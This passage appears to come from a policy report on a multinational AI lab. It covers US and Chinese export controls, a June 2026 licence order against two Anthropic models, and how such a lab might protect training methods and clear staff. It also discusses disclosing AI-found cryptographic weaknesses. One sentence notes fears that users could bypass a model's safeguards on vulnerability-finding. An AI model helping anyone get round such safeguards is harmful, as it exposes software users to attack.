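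Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, take a middle position. They note that the cost of the leading models multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year and that two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They think independent capability is only partly feasible for all but a few states, whereas Abecassis and colleagues conclude from similar figures that bridge powers can reach the frontier together. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states pool capability regionally, secure guarantees of access to foreign models, and use models whose weights are public.

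### American controls on models and chips

In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the unpublished weights of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally repealed the rule in late 2026, according to an investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

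American rules now concentrate on chips. BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on chip exports. Under the rule, as described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips need a licence if they go into data centres that provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. Chips for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand also need one, unless the recipient is a qualifying company headquartered in the United States.

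These conditions would affect in-kind contributions to a joint lab. If Brazil offered a data centre, it would need an American licence for the chips, while a qualifying American company building one in Brazil would not. A lab that gave Chinese companies significant computing power would need a licence for its chips even if the lab was in Europe.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

Commerce can also control a single model without a general rule by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic one about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

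The letter came three days after the models' launch, according to the cybersecurity site HEAL Security. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called it the first known case of the United States applying export controls to a particular frontier model. The government was concerned that users could bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's help with tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic described the problem as narrow.

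Anthropic could not quickly separate its foreign users from its American ones. Kahn (2026) reports that the company disabled both models for everyone the same evening. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The Commerce Department withdrew the letter on 30 June, 18 days after sending it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed that Anthropic no longer needed a licence, even for deemed exports, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

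Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) confirms that the order covered foreign staff inside the United States. If an American company supplied a model to a joint lab, a similar letter could bar every non-American colleague from using it. The partners might also be unable to read the order, since the government had not published the June letter when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) examined it.

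### Deemed exports of training methods

The 2025 rule covered model weights, and the June letter reportedly restricted models. Neither was aimed at training methods. A training method that matches no entry on the Commerce Control List probably falls into the residual class, EAR99. An engineer in California could then normally explain it to a French or Indian colleague without a licence, even if it was worth more than the model.

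This freedom could end quickly if Commerce added training methods to the Commerce Control List or sent a company a letter restricting one. Under the deemed export rule, the lab would then need a licence to explain the method to a foreign colleague. A lab that kept its methods secret could not use the fundamental research exclusion.

Any member with a copy of the weights could end the other members' control by posting it online. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights once they are public and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. American licensing of weights could also be challenged in court. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections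 into any licensing system.

### China's draft list

China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's October report *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners' access to it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

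The list is still a draft, but exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final version takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's October article *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

Under the Chinese draft, a Chinese member could keep a restricted model on servers in China and let the lab query it without a licence, but might need a licence to install it in Europe. The American letter of June also covered remote access, since it applied to Anthropic's foreign customers, who were already using its models that way. A lab with both countries as members could therefore use a Chinese component remotely but could not use an American one in any form.

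### A control plan for the lab

The lab could divide its secrets as ITER does. Methods a member brought would remain that member's property, and methods the staff developed together would belong to the lab. Every member government should expect to learn the joint methods, because its citizens would work on them and no inspector could check what they said at home. The technology control plan could realistically keep joint methods from outsiders, and a member's own methods from the other members.

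The table sets out a possible plan. "In use" means that NASA or ITER has such a rule, but there is little public evidence on whether it prevents leaks.

| Item | Rule for an AI lab | Experience at NASA or ITER |
|---|---|---|
| Members' own secrets | Members list them in outline before sending staff | In use at ITER, where suppliers can claim too much |
| Classification | A method's author and an export officer classify it separately | Failed at NASA, which accepted a supplier's mistake |
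| Licences | Each government licenses whole categories of work for all cleared staff | Failed at NASA, which used its broad licence only once |
| Access | A list names who may open each protected method, and until when | In use at NASA |
| Rooms and computers | Weights stay at one site, and protected code is on separate systems | In use at NASA |
| Records | The code store logs each time someone opens or copies a file | Failed at NASA, where each centre kept its own records |
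| Meetings and chat | A host checks who is present, and protected methods stay out of general channels | In use at NASA, with gaps for informal talk |
| Contributed parts | Two teams test them separately | Worked at ITER, where a comparison exposed a wire maker's error |
| Safety | Named reviewers may open any method used in a joint model | Failed at ITER, where the lesson of the misfitting vessel sectors spread late |
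| Audits | Outsiders check a sample of records and interview staff | Failed at NASA, where auditors filled in a yes-or-no checklist |
| Breaches | Staff report them within a day, with leniency for honest mistakes | Partly worked at NASA, which corrected the cause but took 18 months to notice |
| Use by members | Governments promise not to pass methods on | In use at both, which rely on trust |

#### Licences that survive a dispute

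The licence is the hardest part to get right, because a separate application for each transfer can take months and an AI lab might change its methods every week. Each government would therefore have to approve categories in advance, such as "training methods developed at the lab". A fixed list of items, like the one in NASA's broad licence, would soon be out of date.

If the lab's treaty copied the exceptions for national law in the ITER and space station agreements, any member could withdraw even a good licence overnight, as Commerce in effect did to Anthropic. The members could promise not to use export law to keep each other's cleared staff from joint methods. In the United States this promise would probably require legislation, which the negotiators of the station agreement avoided. A weaker promise of 90 days' notice before withdrawal would at least give the lab time to finish a training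 run or replace a component.

The lab should also write one standard access agreement for everyone. In 2007, American contractors' separate drafts held up training for Europe's cargo ship.

#### Which methods are worth protecting

Protecting every method would slow the lab down for little benefit. If better algorithms keep halving the computing power needed about every eight months, a method that saves a share *s* of the computing is worth about 8 × log₂(1/(1 − *s*)) months of progress:

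- A 5% saving is worth about 18 days.
- A 20% saving is worth about two and a half months.
- A 50% saving is worth eight months.

A ten-business-day review, the Pentagon's limit for spacecraft data, would use up most of the value of the 5% method. The lab could let all its cleared staff share small improvements and reserve separate teams for methods that save at least half the computing. The formula would undervalue a method that made something possible for the first time, so staff would still need to use judgement. Faster progress would shorten all these periods.

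Protecting fewer methods would also make informal conversations easier to manage, because staff are more likely to remember a short list of subjects they can't discuss.

The technology control plan has to let safety reviewers see even members' own methods. A member that refused to show a method could still use it at home, but the lab should not build the result of that method into a joint model.

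### Clearing staff by nationality, employer or role

The lab could base access to protected methods on nationality, employer or job. Export law usually starts from nationality, and the June letter barred all foreigners. A joint lab could hardly work this way. If seven members each closed their contributions to the other six, a team with one person from each country could not open any of those contributions together. Nationality is also a poor guide to whether a particular engineer would sell a secret.

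CERN went by people's employers when it ended its cooperation with Russian institutes. This test would do little to separate a joint lab's own staff, who would all work for the lab. It would help with visitors and people on loan from a member, who would still have an employer at home, and the lab could keep them away from the most valuable methods. But permanent staff also leave and take what they have learned with them.

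A waiting period before departing staff could join another developer would reduce the loss, because their knowledge would go out of date, but it would not stop an engineer from sharing what she knew with her government on the day she left.

Access by role fits the work best, and NASA's individual plans for visitors already use it. But a role does not satisfy export law by itself, so access by role would have to operate under the members' licences for all cleared staff.

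The members would still have to agree on who does the clearing:

- One government could vet everyone, as American agencies would in the US-led proposal. The other members would have to accept its decisions about their own citizens.
- Each government could vet its own citizens, but it could then vouch for its own spy.
- A joint panel could decide, but if every member had a veto, one could exclude another's citizens for political reasons.

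A combination would limit these weaknesses. Each government would check its own citizens to a common standard, and a majority of a joint panel could refuse someone access to protected methods without blocking the person's employment. Judging by Frazier's example of Japan, agreeing on the standard would take time even among allies. Nationality would still matter for methods that members brought with them, because each method's owner could decide which foreigners to trust with it.

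### What immunity would do

According to Chatham House, CERN's privileges and immunities help protect it from political pressure. In a lab with secrets, immunity would also make leaks harder to punish. If an engineer showed a protected method to her own government as part of her official work, that government could, under a rule like ITER's, vote against waiving her immunity.

The members could write exceptions into the treaty that add the disclosure of protected methods to a list, like ITER's, of subjects on which staff must obey the host's law, and that exclude the accused person's own government from the vote on a waiver. Neither change would help much if the engineer had already gone home, since a state that had asked for the method would be unlikely to prosecute or extradite her.

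Immunity for the organisation would be more useful. International organisations usually have legal protection for their premises and archives, which could stop the host's police from seizing the lab's servers, though it would not stop the host's intelligence service from breaking into them. Immunity would not protect an American supplier from a letter like Anthropic's, because the supplier would remain under American law.

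### Whom the lab would tell about a dangerous discovery

An AI lab may have to protect its models' discoveries as well as its training methods. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the US government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record.

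The New York Times reported that the US National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause but said they had restricted access to the findings.

Two American companies could go to their own government, but a joint lab would answer to several, each with secrets that such a discovery might expose and an intelligence service that might want to use it. Telling the host first would give one member an advantage over its partners. Telling every member at once would follow ITER's principle of equal sharing, but it would give all their intelligence services the means of attack. Publishing the full result, as CERN does with its physics, would give criminals the same means before anyone had replaced the weak algorithm.

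Member states need a warning more urgently than they need the details of the attack. The lab could notify one named official in each state at the same time, say which systems to replace and how soon, and keep the mathematics secret until a fixed publication date. It would also have to tell the people who maintain the affected software. Naming a weak algorithm, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not do, carries some risk because other researchers would then know where to look.

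Export law could hinder the warning. The United States controls exports of some encryption technology, and in 1999 NASA planned to leave Russia out of any encryption licence for the space station. An American who worked on the discovery might need a licence to explain it to a foreign colleague in the same office, unless the members' general licence covered such findings.

The lab could not count on keeping a weakness secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, so another developer might do the same. In a December 2026 article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that no one can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The lab's staff would be the first to know, and some might feel bound to tell their governments before the official notice. A notice issued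 within hours would leave them less time to do so than one that a council of governments might need weeks to agree on.
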